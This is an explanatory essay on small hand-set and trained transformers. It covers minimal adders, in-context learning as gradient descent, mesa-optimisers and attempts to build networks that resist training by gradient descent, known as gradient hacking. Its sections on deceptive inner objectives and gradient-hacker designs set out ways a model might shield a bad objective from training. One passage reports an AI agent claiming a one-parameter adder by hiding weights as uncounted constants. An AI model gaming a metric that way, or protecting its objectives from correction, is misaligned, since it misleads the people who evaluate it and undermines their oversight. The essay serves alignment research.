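The ratio between the trained and hand-set records fluctuates because each record is only an upper bound on the number of parameters needed. A 10-parameter hand-set adder showed that 10 are enough, and a later one used only 5. Similarly, a 57-parameter trained network shows that training can succeed at 57 parameters, but doesn't rule out success with fewer. Dividing one upper bound by the other therefore doesn't bound the true ratio in either direction. This ratio mostly reflects which table had attracted more effort that month. The trained record fell about 100-fold from Claude Code's first attempt, largely because people found better architectures and training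 examples.

A failed training run doesn't prove that training needs the removed parameters either, because the same reduction can work in a model of a different size. When Zarechnev made the whole network share one set of normalisation weights, a six-dimensional version reached only 61.5% accuracy, but the change worked in five dimensions. Limiting the attention output to a simpler matrix cut the six-dimensional version's accuracy to 0.08% but didn't harm the five-dimensional version.

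The counting rules matter at least as much. Litzenberger's code, *TinyAdder*, includes versions counted at 95, 36 and 9 parameters. The count of 95 includes every nonzero number. The count of 36 leaves out weights that only copy a value, and counts a value used in several places once. The 9-parameter version removes duplicates so aggressively, and generates so many numbers from simple sequences, that Litzenberger admits it is pushing the rules. The count of 95 can't fairly be compared with the 57 parameters of Zarechnev's trained network either, because that network would have well over 100 if every shared matrix were written out.

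*About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a similar contest run by Paradigm, an investment firm. Entrants must count frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as trained parameters. Zarechnev's fixed spiral, which AdderBoard doesn't count, might count under those rules, depending on how the code stores it. The slope of ln 10 in Litzenberger's hand-set design is a comparable case. The whole design depends on it, and Litzenberger concedes that it arguably ought to count.

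One session of Ganesan's system produced the five-parameter adder. In the next session, an agent claimed to have reached one parameter in two and a half minutes. It had turned four of the weights into constants in the Python code, which the parameter counter didn't include. Ganesan then counted constants that act as weights, and the total went back to five. The agents disclosed the loophole when asked about possible objections to their work.

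Some evidence for a real gap between hand-set and trained weights comes from outside the contest totals. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, began with a hand construction that needs about ten parameters in theory. Some of its weights have to be 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and it is hard to reach values spread so widely by training. The model that worked in practice had 181 parameters and used convolution, which ordinary transformers don't. This is more informative than comparing two tables, because Liu had a particular solution in mind and could see which part of it was hard to learn by training.

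To compare hand-set and trained weights fairly, someone would need to fix one architecture and one way of counting parameters, set working weights by hand, and then train the same architecture from many random starts. The Hacker News user ks2048 asked for almost exactly this. Until someone does it, AdderBoard shows only that an exact algorithm can fit into very few parameters.

### Training that starts from the hand-set weights

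No published run appears to have started training from a hand-set adder's weights, or from slightly altered copies of them. Zarechnev's networks all started from random values. A run that started from either would test persistence directly and need little compute.

Simple arithmetic suggests that training would make Litzenberger's network much less accurate. The network has to subtract the digits it has written at exactly the scale at which it added the inputs. If a training step changed the ratio between the two scales by one part in a billion, a sum near ten billion would be off by about ten, and the last two digits would be unreliable. A typical step with the optimiser Adam changes a weight by around 0.001, a million times more than that. The network would probably still get the first two or three digits right and the rest wrong. Further training might reduce the loss again, but it would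 be unlikely to restore a ratio accurate to eleven digits when a method that needs less precision would work.

The five-parameter adder would be a more interesting test. Its carry gate is a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, so it should pass back a usable gradient unless the chosen weights make it too steep. Training the adder on ordinary addition problems would show whether the carry mechanism stays the same, changes into a different one or stops working.

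The closest existing experiment, in *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, uses a different task. A transformer with hand-set weights finds the shortest path between two points in a network by searching outwards one step at a time. After the weights were disturbed, training by gradient descent brought the loss back down. Training can evidently find a good solution when it starts near a hand-set design. But low loss doesn't show that training restored the original search, because a different method with similar weights could reach an equally low loss.

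ACCount37, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion, had considered the more ambitious idea of placing a ready-made adder inside a language model before its main training begins. ACCount37 expected that many hand-made circuits would not survive the large gradients of early training unless the designer froze them or made them "gradient resistant". Even if the adder survived, the rest of the model would have to learn to use it and to send it numbers in the right format, and might end up using it for something other than addition. As a first trial, ACCount37 suggested scattering 200 frozen copies across the layers and adding extra sums to the training data, so that the model had many chances to learn to use one. Freezing would keep the adder's own weights unchanged, but the model could still learn to ignore its output.

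## Learning by gradient descent inside a hand-built attention layer

AdderBoard compares hand-set and trained networks of different shapes. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues at ETH Zürich and Google, 2023) makes a fairer comparison on another task. The researchers set the weights of one attention layer by hand, trained layers of the same shape from random starts, and found that the trained layers matched the hand-set one almost exactly.

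The task is a simple form of in-context learning. A language model given a few worked examples in its prompt can often handle a new case without any change to its weights. One proposed explanation is that the network runs a small learning algorithm on the examples as it processes them. Ordinary training changes the network's weights over many prompts, whereas this inner algorithm would work within a single prompt and change only the residual stream.

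### One step of learning in one layer

Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, and the inner algorithm fits a linear model that predicts Wx. Its loss is the average squared error, (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖². One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

Each term multiplies the error on an example by that example's input. The prediction for a new input x therefore changes by

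ΔW x = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x).

This has the form of attention. The dot product xᵢ · x can be the score between a key and a query, and the error Wxᵢ − yᵢ can be the value. The layer doesn't need to store ΔW, because it can compute its effect on each prediction directly.

The construction puts xᵢ and yᵢ side by side in one token and uses these matrices, where I is the identity matrix and W₀ is the inner model's starting point:

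```
W_K = W_Q = | I   0 |      W_V = | 0    0 |      P = (η/N) I
            | 0   0 |            | W₀  −I |
```

The key and query matrices copy x and drop y. The value matrix computes W₀x − y and writes it where y was. The attention head's last matrix, P, multiplies the result by η/N. The token for the new input initially holds −W₀x in place of a target, and the network's final matrix flips the sign of the answer.

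The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax of standard attention. Its attention weights can therefore be negative or larger than one.

For example, take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x. Let W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, and predict y at x = 3.

| Example | Key | Value, W₀x − y | Score for x = 3 | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
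| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The total is −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −3, and flipping the sign gives a prediction of 3. Gradient descent gives the same answer, because ΔW = −0.1 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = 1 and the new model predicts 1 × 3. The true value is 6, so one step has moved the prediction halfway from 0 to the true value.

The layer also updates the two examples by subtracting the new model's predictions from their targets, which fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second copy of the layer can then fit what remains of the targets, which raises the prediction at x = 3 to 4.5, and a third copy raises it to 5.25. A stack of K layers performs K steps of gradient descent.

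The learning rate is part of the weights, so the layer has to use the same one for every prompt. In this example, η = 0.4 would reach W = 2 in one step. But with the points (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, the same rate would overshoot to W = 8.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one target. Each prompt's targets came from a new random linear function, so the layer could not memorise the answers. For comparison, they used the hand-set layer with W₀ = 0 and tuned only η, choosing the value that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

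The trained and hand-set layers had the same loss. Their predictions nearly matched on 10,000 further tasks, as did the sensitivity of those predictions to each input number. For a linear model, these sensitivities are the entries of W, so the two layers were fitting nearly the same model to each prompt.

Lžičař's compiled programs showed that networks with the same outputs can have different mechanisms, so the weights matter too. The weights of a linear attention layer affect its output only through two matrix products, the key matrix with the query matrix and P with the value matrix. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for this with a single scaling factor, the trained products looked the same as the designed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and designed weights also had the same loss. This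 is a demanding test, because averaging the weights of two networks that solve a task differently usually produces a network that performs badly.

They also tested both layers on inputs unlike those in training. Widening the range of the inputs or enlarging the targets increased both layers' errors by the same amount. Neither layer was tuned for repeated use, and both quickly diverged when applied repeatedly. When every update was scaled down to 75%, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions.

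A proof by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explains why the match is so close. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, they showed that when the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the hand-set weights with the right learning rate give the lowest loss a single linear attention layer can reach. They also cite a later proof by other researchers that training the layer by gradient descent converges to this optimum.

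The parity experiments turned out differently because a transformer could fit the training strings by counting, without learning the step-by-step method. Here, no other method available to the layer does better than the designed one. The researchers also made agreement more likely by removing the softmax and putting each input and its target in the same token. The agreement comes from a task and an architecture that suit each other unusually well.

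The same proof suggests that the hand-set layer would persist under further training on this kind of prompt, because it should be at a stable minimum, apart from the harmless rescaling. The design also tolerates small errors, unlike Litzenberger's adder. A 1% error in η changes the first prediction in the worked example from 3 to 3.03.

A second hand-built transformer suggests how much the choice of design matters. Akyürek and colleagues used several layers, including MLPs, to perform a single step of gradient descent. Their construction proves just as well that a transformer can represent this step, but von Oswald and colleagues note that it is unclear whether training finds weights like those.

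### Closer to an ordinary transformer

Restoring standard transformer components weakened the match with gradient descent. A single softmax head could not reproduce one step of gradient descent, because softmax weights are always positive and the construction needs a negative weight whenever xᵢ and x point in opposite directions. Two heads did much better. For a small score s, e^s is approximately 1 + s, so subtracting one head's output from the other's can cancel the 1s and leave something close to linear attention. The trained heads did roughly this, with the unwanted parts of their key–query products nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Layer normalisation also weakened the match, probably because it discards information about the size of the inputs and targets.

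Ordinary prompts put an input and its target in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues did the same, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to copy each target into the same token as its input. The network then matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, apparently because the first layer was used for copying. Training took about ten times as long and worked only with softmax in the first layer. Just before the loss fell, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as expected if it was learning to copy.

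An MLP placed before the attention layer extends the method to curves. The MLP turns each input into features, and the attention layer fits a linear model to them. On sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, the trained transformer closely matched an MLP whose output layer took one ordinary step of gradient descent.

### Where training departs from the design

Trained transformers with two or more layers beat plain gradient descent that takes one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described these transformers better. Besides updating the targets, each layer of GD++ changes the inputs from x to (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X holds all the example inputs and γ is one extra number. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, γ = 0.05 reduces these to about 2.5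 and 0.9, so a single learning rate suits both directions much better.

When the two layers shared their weights, GD++ matched them almost perfectly with γ as the only added parameter. For five layers that did not share weights, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. The outputs still agreed, but averaging the trained and designed weights usually raised the loss, so the evidence that the mechanism is the same is weaker for deeper networks. The researchers also devised GD++ after seeing that plain gradient descent did not fit.

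Even a single layer departs from the original design if its training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best layer then performs preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. For a direction with variance λ, and n examples per prompt, the step size is

1 / ((n + 1)λ/n + S/n),

where S is the sum of the variances in all directions. With 20 examples and variances of 10 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.09 and 0.63. The larger step speeds up learning in the direction where the inputs say least about the answer. The S/n term makes every step more cautious when there are few examples.

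These step sizes are fixed in the weights rather than computed from the prompt, so they suit the variances in the training data and may be badly wrong for others.

The softmax can change the algorithm in another way. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied a layer that sorts inputs into two classes. Each example is a vector zᵢ, equal to the input multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and the inner loss is L(θ) = (1/n) Σ exp(−θ · zᵢ). They trained the layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent on this loss. It learned normalised gradient descent instead, which divides the gradient by the current loss:

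θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)/L(θ).

The division comes from the softmax. If the score of example i is −θ · zᵢ, softmax gives it the weight exp(−θ · zᵢ) / Σ exp(−θ · zⱼ), and the denominator is n times the loss. A single head of this kind always divides by that sum, so it can't copy its teacher exactly.

The trained layer stays about as close to plain gradient descent as softmax allows, so Zhang and Cao's suggestion that transformers may discover algorithms distinct from the ones that supervise them overstates the difference in this case. The learned step size is about e^(σ²/2) times the teacher's, where σ² is the variance of the inputs. Because e^(σ²/2) is also roughly the loss on a typical training prompt, multiplying by it nearly cancels the layer's division by the actual loss.

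The difference becomes large when the layer runs in a loop, because plain gradient steps shrink as the loss falls and normalised steps don't. If σ = 1 and the loss has fallen to 0.01, the trained layer's step is about 165 times as large as the teacher's. In this case the larger steps are useful because they find a good boundary between the classes sooner. But someone who compared the layer with its teacher only on training prompts could easily think they were the same.

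*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) is closer to a test of persistence. It builds on *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), in which a linear attention layer must output the model W. In a single pass, the layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of n/(n + d + 1), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. For ten examples and ten inputs, that step leaves about 52% of the squared error, although ten exact examples are enough to determine W. If the layer can write intermediate versions of W and read them back, it learns to take many steps and recovers W almost exactly.

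Cai and Cao first trained such a layer to imitate gradient descent, then continued training it on the true answers. The second stage rewarded every intermediate version for being close to the truth, so it favoured faster methods. The layer moved from plain gradient descent to something close to the Heavy-Ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Heavy-Ball with that fraction set to zero is gradient descent, so the new algorithm is a modification of the installed one. The proof requires very large inputs, a special starting point and one frozen block of weights, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would.

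### Do pretrained language models learn this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models might learn from their prompts through similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of the process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raise the main objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They accept that the hand-built weights prove a transformer can represent gradient descent, but doubt that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The experiments on trained layers provide little evidence on this question, because those layers were trained only on prompts of regression examples, whereas language models are trained to predict ordinary text.

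A follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), narrows this gap. Its networks were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Some were standard networks with seven softmax layers, MLPs and layer normalisation. In the simplest sequences, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a fixed but unknown matrix. After training, a simple linear readout could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. The networks had therefore learned to pair inputs with targets, as the hand construction requires, without being given the pairs. The paper concludes that later layers then perform gradient-based learning. However, regression is the obvious way to predict these sequences, but not English text.

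Shen and colleagues also compared the construction with real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-set key and query matrices would be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence, because rotating the residual stream would fill the hand-set matrices with nonzero numbers. They also object that P contains η/N, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples. This is a fair criticism of the linear layer, but softmax averages, which may largely solve the problem in real models.

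The order of the examples provides better evidence, because gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its answers changed considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two methods that can depend on order. LLaMA-7B's in-context learning is therefore not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, although it could still be an approximate or order-dependent version.

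They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples it would have seen in the prompt. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49% on four tasks. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, comparable to what prompting achieved with only a few. A likely reason is that the examples in a prompt serve partly to identify a task the model has already learned.

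But the hand construction fits a small linear model held in the activations, rather than fine-tuning the whole network. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, in the middle or near the end of the network, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network, so they could have missed an inner model elsewhere.

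Some evidence points the other way. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) reported that prompting and fine-tuning change a GPT model's behaviour and internal activity in similar ways. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in one of the similarity scores behind this result. The score normalised the activations before subtracting the original state, so two unrelated random changes can get 0.25. Without that normalisation, the average similarity was only about 0.10.

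Deutch and colleagues also ran the comparison on untrained networks, which can't learn from prompts. The untrained networks scored about as high as the trained ones on changes to attention outputs. But the trained network did clearly better on changes to attention patterns in three of five datasets, so that part of the original finding is somewhat better supported than the re-analysis suggests.

They also identified a structural mismatch. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, but in a forward pass an early layer can't receive anything from a later one. They wrote a version of fine-tuning with stop-gradient operations, which pass values forward but block gradients, so that each layer learns only from its own output. With this change, average scores rose but remained low, going from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention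 patterns.

Calling a process gradient descent can be misleading. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt's effect on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the weights of its MLP, and that adding tokens one at a time gives a series of such changes resembling gradient descent. But they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss, and the result holds even for an untrained network. That description is informative only if the loss is recognisable in advance. For linear attention with suitable weights, they recovered the ordinary squared error.

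Behaviour alone may not settle the question either. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning in language models resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. These methods can be hard to distinguish because a single step of gradient descent from W₀ = 0 always predicts a sum of the targets weighted by the similarity of each example to the new input. In the worked example, the prediction of 3 is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6).

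The evidence shows that prompting is not always exactly equivalent to fine-tuning, at least in the small, older models used in these studies. Language models may still sometimes fit a small inner model by something like gradient descent.

### An inner learner with the training objective

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for trained networks that search for ways to meet an objective. The follow-up uses the term more loosely, to stress that the algorithm came from training and not from the architecture. A single layer fits the original definition poorly because it applies one fixed formula, never compares different values of W, and never computes the loss it is reducing. A stack of layers that improves W step by step fits better, since gradient descent is a simple kind of search.

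Under the looser usage, a network can both represent and learn an inner optimiser, at least if the network is small and the training data suitable. This removes one possible objection to the hypothesis, that gradient descent could never produce another learning algorithm inside a network.

The layer's weights do not determine what this inner algorithm learns, just as Loom's weights do not determine which game it plays. Given the examples (1, −2) and (2, −4), the same layer fits W = −1 instead of W = 1.

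Hubinger and colleagues describe a danger that arises when a model's inner objective differs from the training objective. Here the inner algorithm reduces squared error on the examples, while training reduces squared error on the new input. The layer predicts the new input by fitting the examples, so reducing the inner loss helps reduce the training loss. Preconditioned and normalised gradient descent don't change this, because they reduce the same inner loss in different ways.

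A designer could easily give the layer a conflicting objective. Changing −I to I in the value matrix makes the layer fit the negatives of the targets, so it predicts −3 in the worked example and its squared error rises from 9 to 81. But this objective affects every prediction, so training would have a strong signal to correct it. A deceptive objective would have to remain in the network for later while leaving the training loss low. The regression layer cannot test whether that is possible, because it cannot represent the fact that it is in training, and it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.

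## Attempts to build a network that resists gradient descent

Flipping one sign gives von Oswald and colleagues' attention layer a bad objective, but further training would soon correct it. To demonstrate gradient hacking, a designer would have to build a network whose bad objective survives training because of something the network itself computes. Several people tried this between 2021 and 2023, mostly on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. None succeeded, but their attempts show fairly precisely what goes wrong.

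### Failing on purpose when the objective changes

Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* suggests that, to resist gradient descent, a deceptive model would only need to "create a ridge in the loss landscape". The loss landscape is the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. The post's example, taken from a footnote by Hubinger and colleagues, is a model that checks whether its objective has changed and performs very badly if it has.

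*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) explains why a network can't protect its objective by failing suddenly when that objective changes. A gradient measures only the effect of an infinitesimal change. Suppose a single weight, θ = 3, encodes the objective, and a check makes the network fail whenever θ differs from 3 by more than 0.01. Between 2.99 and 3.01 the check has no effect on the loss, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and any other small gradient on θ will move it to the edge of that range. According to the post, Hubinger no longer endorses the example.

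The post also argues that the loss can't rise on both sides of 3, because if a small increase in θ raises the loss, a small decrease must lower it. This is true only where the gradient isn't zero. At a stable minimum the loss does rise on both sides, so a check that fails gradually, with a penalty of (θ − 3)², could work if the 3 were fixed. In a real network, though, the 3 would be another trainable weight, c.

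Suppose the training task pushes θ down at a constant rate b, and the check adds a penalty s(θ − c)². The penalty pulls θ back towards c, but it pulls c towards θ just as hard. The gap between them soon settles, and then both fall at about b/2, half the speed at which θ would fall without the check. The strength s is also a weight, and reducing it lowers the loss, so training gradually removes the check.

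### EleutherAI's design

EleutherAI, a research group that organises on the chat platform Discord, made the most detailed attempt to design a gradient hacker by hand. Leo Gao (2021), in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, describes a network with these parts:

- an honest subnetwork, h, which does the task the trainers want
- a malicious subnetwork, m, which has a different task
- two functions, f and g, which turn each training input into a question for m and a target answer
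- a second loss, which measures how far m's answer is from the target
- an enforcement mechanism, which distorts h's output when the second loss is high.

For example, the trainers might want a network that sorts scientific papers by subject. The function f could pick out the body of each paper and g could pick out its abstract, so that m would have to learn to write summaries. The network would sort papers correctly only when m summarised them well, so gradient descent would train m on a task that the trainers never chose.

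For this to work, m has to change while f, g, the second loss and the enforcement mechanism all stay the same. Gradient descent makes no such distinction. Suppose h is always right, m answers 4 when the target is 6, and the enforcement mechanism adds k times the squared gap to h's output. If the training loss is squared error, it equals k² × gap⁴. Gradient descent can reduce this by changing m's answer, changing the target or reducing k, and it does all three. With equal and very small steps, the outcome depends on the initial value of k:

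| k at the start | k at the end | m's answer at the end | Target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.13 | 5.87 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 5 | 5 |

A weak penalty switches off before m has learned much, while a strong one stays on but half of the gap closes because the target becomes easier. This calculation holds h fixed, but in practice h could learn to subtract the distortion. Gao expected that the target would become easier until it was constant, and that the enforcement mechanism would stop working altogether.

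Gao considered four ways to protect a part of the network from updates. The simplest is to multiply that part's output by zero. The part then gets no gradient, but it also can't affect anything.

Another approach is to make h depend on the protected part, so that any change to that part would harm h and training would reverse it. This works only if the protected part is already optimal for h. Otherwise training will change it to suit h.

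A stop-gradient could protect f and g. Some architectures and training methods already contain one, and a network might imitate one with a staircase function. For example, rounding to the nearest tenth turns 0.537 into 0.5, and since small changes to the input don't change the output, no gradient passes back. But Gao doubted that training could easily learn such a staircase or would keep it stable. Numerical error could also block gradients. In low-precision training, software multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and it reduces the factor when any gradient gets too large. A mechanism that produced huge gradients in one part of the network could therefore make the software reduce the factor until gradients elsewhere round to zero.

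None of this would help with the second loss or the enforcement mechanism, since both have to pass gradients back to m. Gao thought the best option for these was fixed operations in the architecture. An attention head comes close: it could use m's answer as the query, the target as the key and h's output as the value, so that h's output would get through only when the answer matched the target. But ordinary attention scores depend on the length of the vectors as well as their direction, so m could raise its score by producing a longer vector instead of a better answer. The head would need to scale its queries and keys to the same length first, and Gao did not consider this reliable across architectures.

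The group ended with neither a working example nor a proof that one is impossible.

### Would a second copy help?

A commenter under Gao's post suggested protecting a mechanism by including it twice. If either copy is enough to produce the desired output, changing one weight in one copy doesn't affect the output, so every weight in both copies should have a gradient close to zero. Gao objected that gradient descent changes all the weights at once. The commenter correctly replied that a weight's gradient is still zero if changing that weight alone wouldn't affect the loss. If every weight's gradient is zero, gradient descent doesn't change any of them.

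Gao then offered a proof. Let C(a, b) be the function that combines the outputs of the two copies. To protect the copies whatever they compute, C must have zero slope in both a and b whenever a = b. The slope of C(x, x) is the sum of those two slopes, so it is zero for every x, and C(x, x) must be constant. The rest of the network therefore receives the same value whatever the copies compute, as long as they agree.

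The proof is sound, but a mechanism that sends only a yes or a no doesn't need protection at every value. Consider

max(0, a + b − 0.5) − max(0, a + b − 1.5).

This equals 0 when both copies output 0 and 1 when both output 1, and small changes around either point have no effect. The copies can therefore pass on one bit without receiving any gradient. This protection comes from the flat parts of the function rather than from the second copy, so replacing a + b with 2a protects a single copy equally well.

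The protection also does not extend to the step that combines the copies. The constants 0.5 and 1.5 are trainable weights, as is any number that later multiplies the result. If the signal raises the loss, gradient descent can cut it off by changing these weights instead. The commenter did not have in mind a separate component for combining the copies, but their effects must combine somewhere before the output.

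### A network that could not be retrained

Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, used a computer search to look for starting weights that would make a network output 1 for every input and keep doing so after it was trained to output sin(x). Each round trained a small network for 70 to 120 steps, measured the result, and used the gradient through the whole training run to improve the starting weights.

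After 100,000 rounds, the search had found a network that resisted gradient descent. Training it on the sine curve left its output flat, although the height of the line fell from about 1.68 to about 1. The search had no way to protect the constant that the network adds at the end, so it set the constant's starting value too high. The size of the drop is consistent with this explanation. Pope's loss was the average absolute error and the step size was 0.01, so the line falls by exactly 0.01 per step while it is above the whole sine curve, or 0.7 over 70 steps.

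Pope first attributed the protection to very large weights, some of them above 100,000. But the network still didn't learn the sine curve in 10,000 steps at 10,000 times the step size, or with a penalty that shrank the weights to roughly normal values. Gao suspected, and Pope confirmed, that all the values in the last hidden layer were negative, so the operation that sets negative values to zero made every unit in that layer output zero. Because those units always output zero, they had no effect on the loss, and neither they nor the layers before them received any gradient.

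Gao also showed how to set this up by hand. Pope's network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then multiplies them by a trained number, γ, and adds another, β. With γ = 0.00001 and β = −0.01, every result is close to −0.01, so the unit outputs zero. A penalty on large weights, which usually weakens unused mechanisms, shrinks γ and β at the same rate here, so the results stay negative.

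But the protected network is useless as a gradient hacker because it can compute only a constant. Like multiplying by zero, the protection works by making the output independent of the input. Pope began a harder experiment, in which the network would start by computing a sine curve and resist training towards a constant, but he had posted no results when a reader later asked about them.

### A mixture in which the worse model wins

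Most designs so far are meant to keep gradient descent from changing the weights. If a bad model in a mixture could read its own share of that mixture, it might instead make training favour it over a better model.

Suppose a network mixes a good model, which has a loss of 0, with a bad one. The good model's weight in the mixture is w and the bad model's is 1 − w. Assume that the total loss is the weighted sum of the two losses, that gradient descent adjusts only w, and that the bad model performs worse as its share shrinks. Specifically, let its loss be

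(ε + δ)/(1 − w) − δ,

where ε and δ are small positive numbers. Multiplying by the bad model's weight, 1 − w, gives the total loss, ε + δw. This rises with w at the rate δ, so gradient descent reduces w until only the bad model is left. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Weight on the good model, w | Bad model's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.145 |
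| 0.99 | 14.95 | 0.1495 |

At a step size of 0.1, w falls by 0.005 per step, so the bad model goes from half of the mixture to all of it in 100 steps. The total loss falls throughout, even though removing the bad model would reduce it to zero. Gradient descent doesn't remove the bad model because its loss grows fast enough, as its share shrinks, to cancel the benefit of the smaller share.

That loss has to grow without limit as w approaches 1. If it can't exceed 10, for example, the total starts to fall once w passes about 0.985, and from there gradient descent removes the bad model.

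The bad model also needs access to the value of w. Engineers don't normally give a network its own weights as input, so it would have to infer w from other signals. A recurrent network might conceivably learn to do this, but it would be harder for a network that processes each example in a single pass, since its earlier layers get no information from the later ones.

A more serious problem is that the mixture freezes the bad model's weights. If gradient descent can also adjust ε and δ, then, because the total loss is ε + δw, it lowers ε at a rate of 1, δ at a rate of w, and w at a rate of only δ. Starting from w = 0.5, both ε and δ fall almost to zero while w moves from 0.5 to 0.4975. The bad model therefore becomes a good one before its share of the mixture has grown by half a percentage point.

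Finally, losses rarely add like this. If the correct answer is x + 1, a model that outputs x and a model that outputs x + 2 each have a squared error of 1, but their average is correct. When a network averages the outputs of a perfect model and a bad one, the error is proportional to 1 − w, and the squared error to (1 − w)². Gradient descent would then phase out the bad model in the table, because the total loss would be (1 − w)(0.1 + 0.05w), which falls as w rises. To prevent this, the bad model's loss would have to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − w)². Losses do add if a system picks one of the two models at random for each answer, but ordinary networks don't combine their parts that way.

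### Larsen and Kwa's challenge

Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, turned the question into a mathematical problem and asked readers to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none exists. They consider a network that reads its own weights as part of its input and trains on a fixed dataset with squared-error loss. Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The weights θ* form a gradient hacker if they meet three conditions:

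1. Some other setting of the weights has a lower loss.
2. Training from any starting point close enough to θ* converges to θ*.
3. From any of those starting points, some of the network's activations, averaged over the dataset, equal the gradient of its loss.

Larsen and Kwa wanted to describe a network that has a destination in weight space and chooses its outputs so that the gradient leads there. The first two conditions describe a suboptimal local minimum, and such minima exist. The third is harder to meet because, to compute its gradient, a network has to work out the effect of every weight, including the weights that do this computation. It also needs the correct answers.

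John Wentworth, one of the commenters, suggested taking a network with a suboptimal local minimum and adding a layer that estimates the gradient but has no connection to the output. Larsen considered this cheating and tightened the definition to require trainable weights connecting the computation to the output. Those weights could start at zero, but the layer contains the correct answers, which it needs to estimate the gradient. If a small disturbance makes one of the weights nonzero, training can strengthen it until the network outputs those answers, moving away from θ* instead of returning to it.

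Another commenter pointed out that in the original version, if the extra layer has no effect on the output, its weights have no effect on the loss, so training won't restore them after a disturbance. Wentworth replied that the designer could hard-code those weights so they couldn't vary. This would satisfy the wording, but the network would then compute its gradient without using it.

James Payor proposed what he called a "troll example", a network whose weights and constants are all zero. Each weight can affect the output only through other weights, so when they are all zero, none gets a gradient. Larsen pointed out that this point isn't stable for most datasets. In the simplest case, the output is u × v and the target is 1. At u = v = 0 neither weight has a gradient, but if both start at 0.01, training increases them until their product reaches 1.

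Stephen Fowler thought the definition might be too strict to reveal much about real gradient hackers. A real model would probably have only partial information about its weights. It also wouldn't need to reach one exact point, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, as with the rescaled attention layers. A minimum of an ordinary network's loss is therefore usually part of a line of equally good points, and training that starts near one of them may end at another. If the network were fed its own weights, these settings might no longer compute the same function, but we would learn little about ordinary models from a proof that relied on such details.

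Nobody appears to have posted a solution or a proof of impossibility since.

### The argument that gradient descent leaves no room

Conjecture's post *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* argues that a gradient hacker probably could not form or survive for long under ideal gradient descent. It bases this argument on five properties.

1. **Gradient descent updates everything at once.** If a mechanism H makes another part of the network, X, produce bad outputs, training weakens H's internal workings, its inputs, its connection to X, X's response to H, and X's effect on the output. H would have to block all of these changes together.
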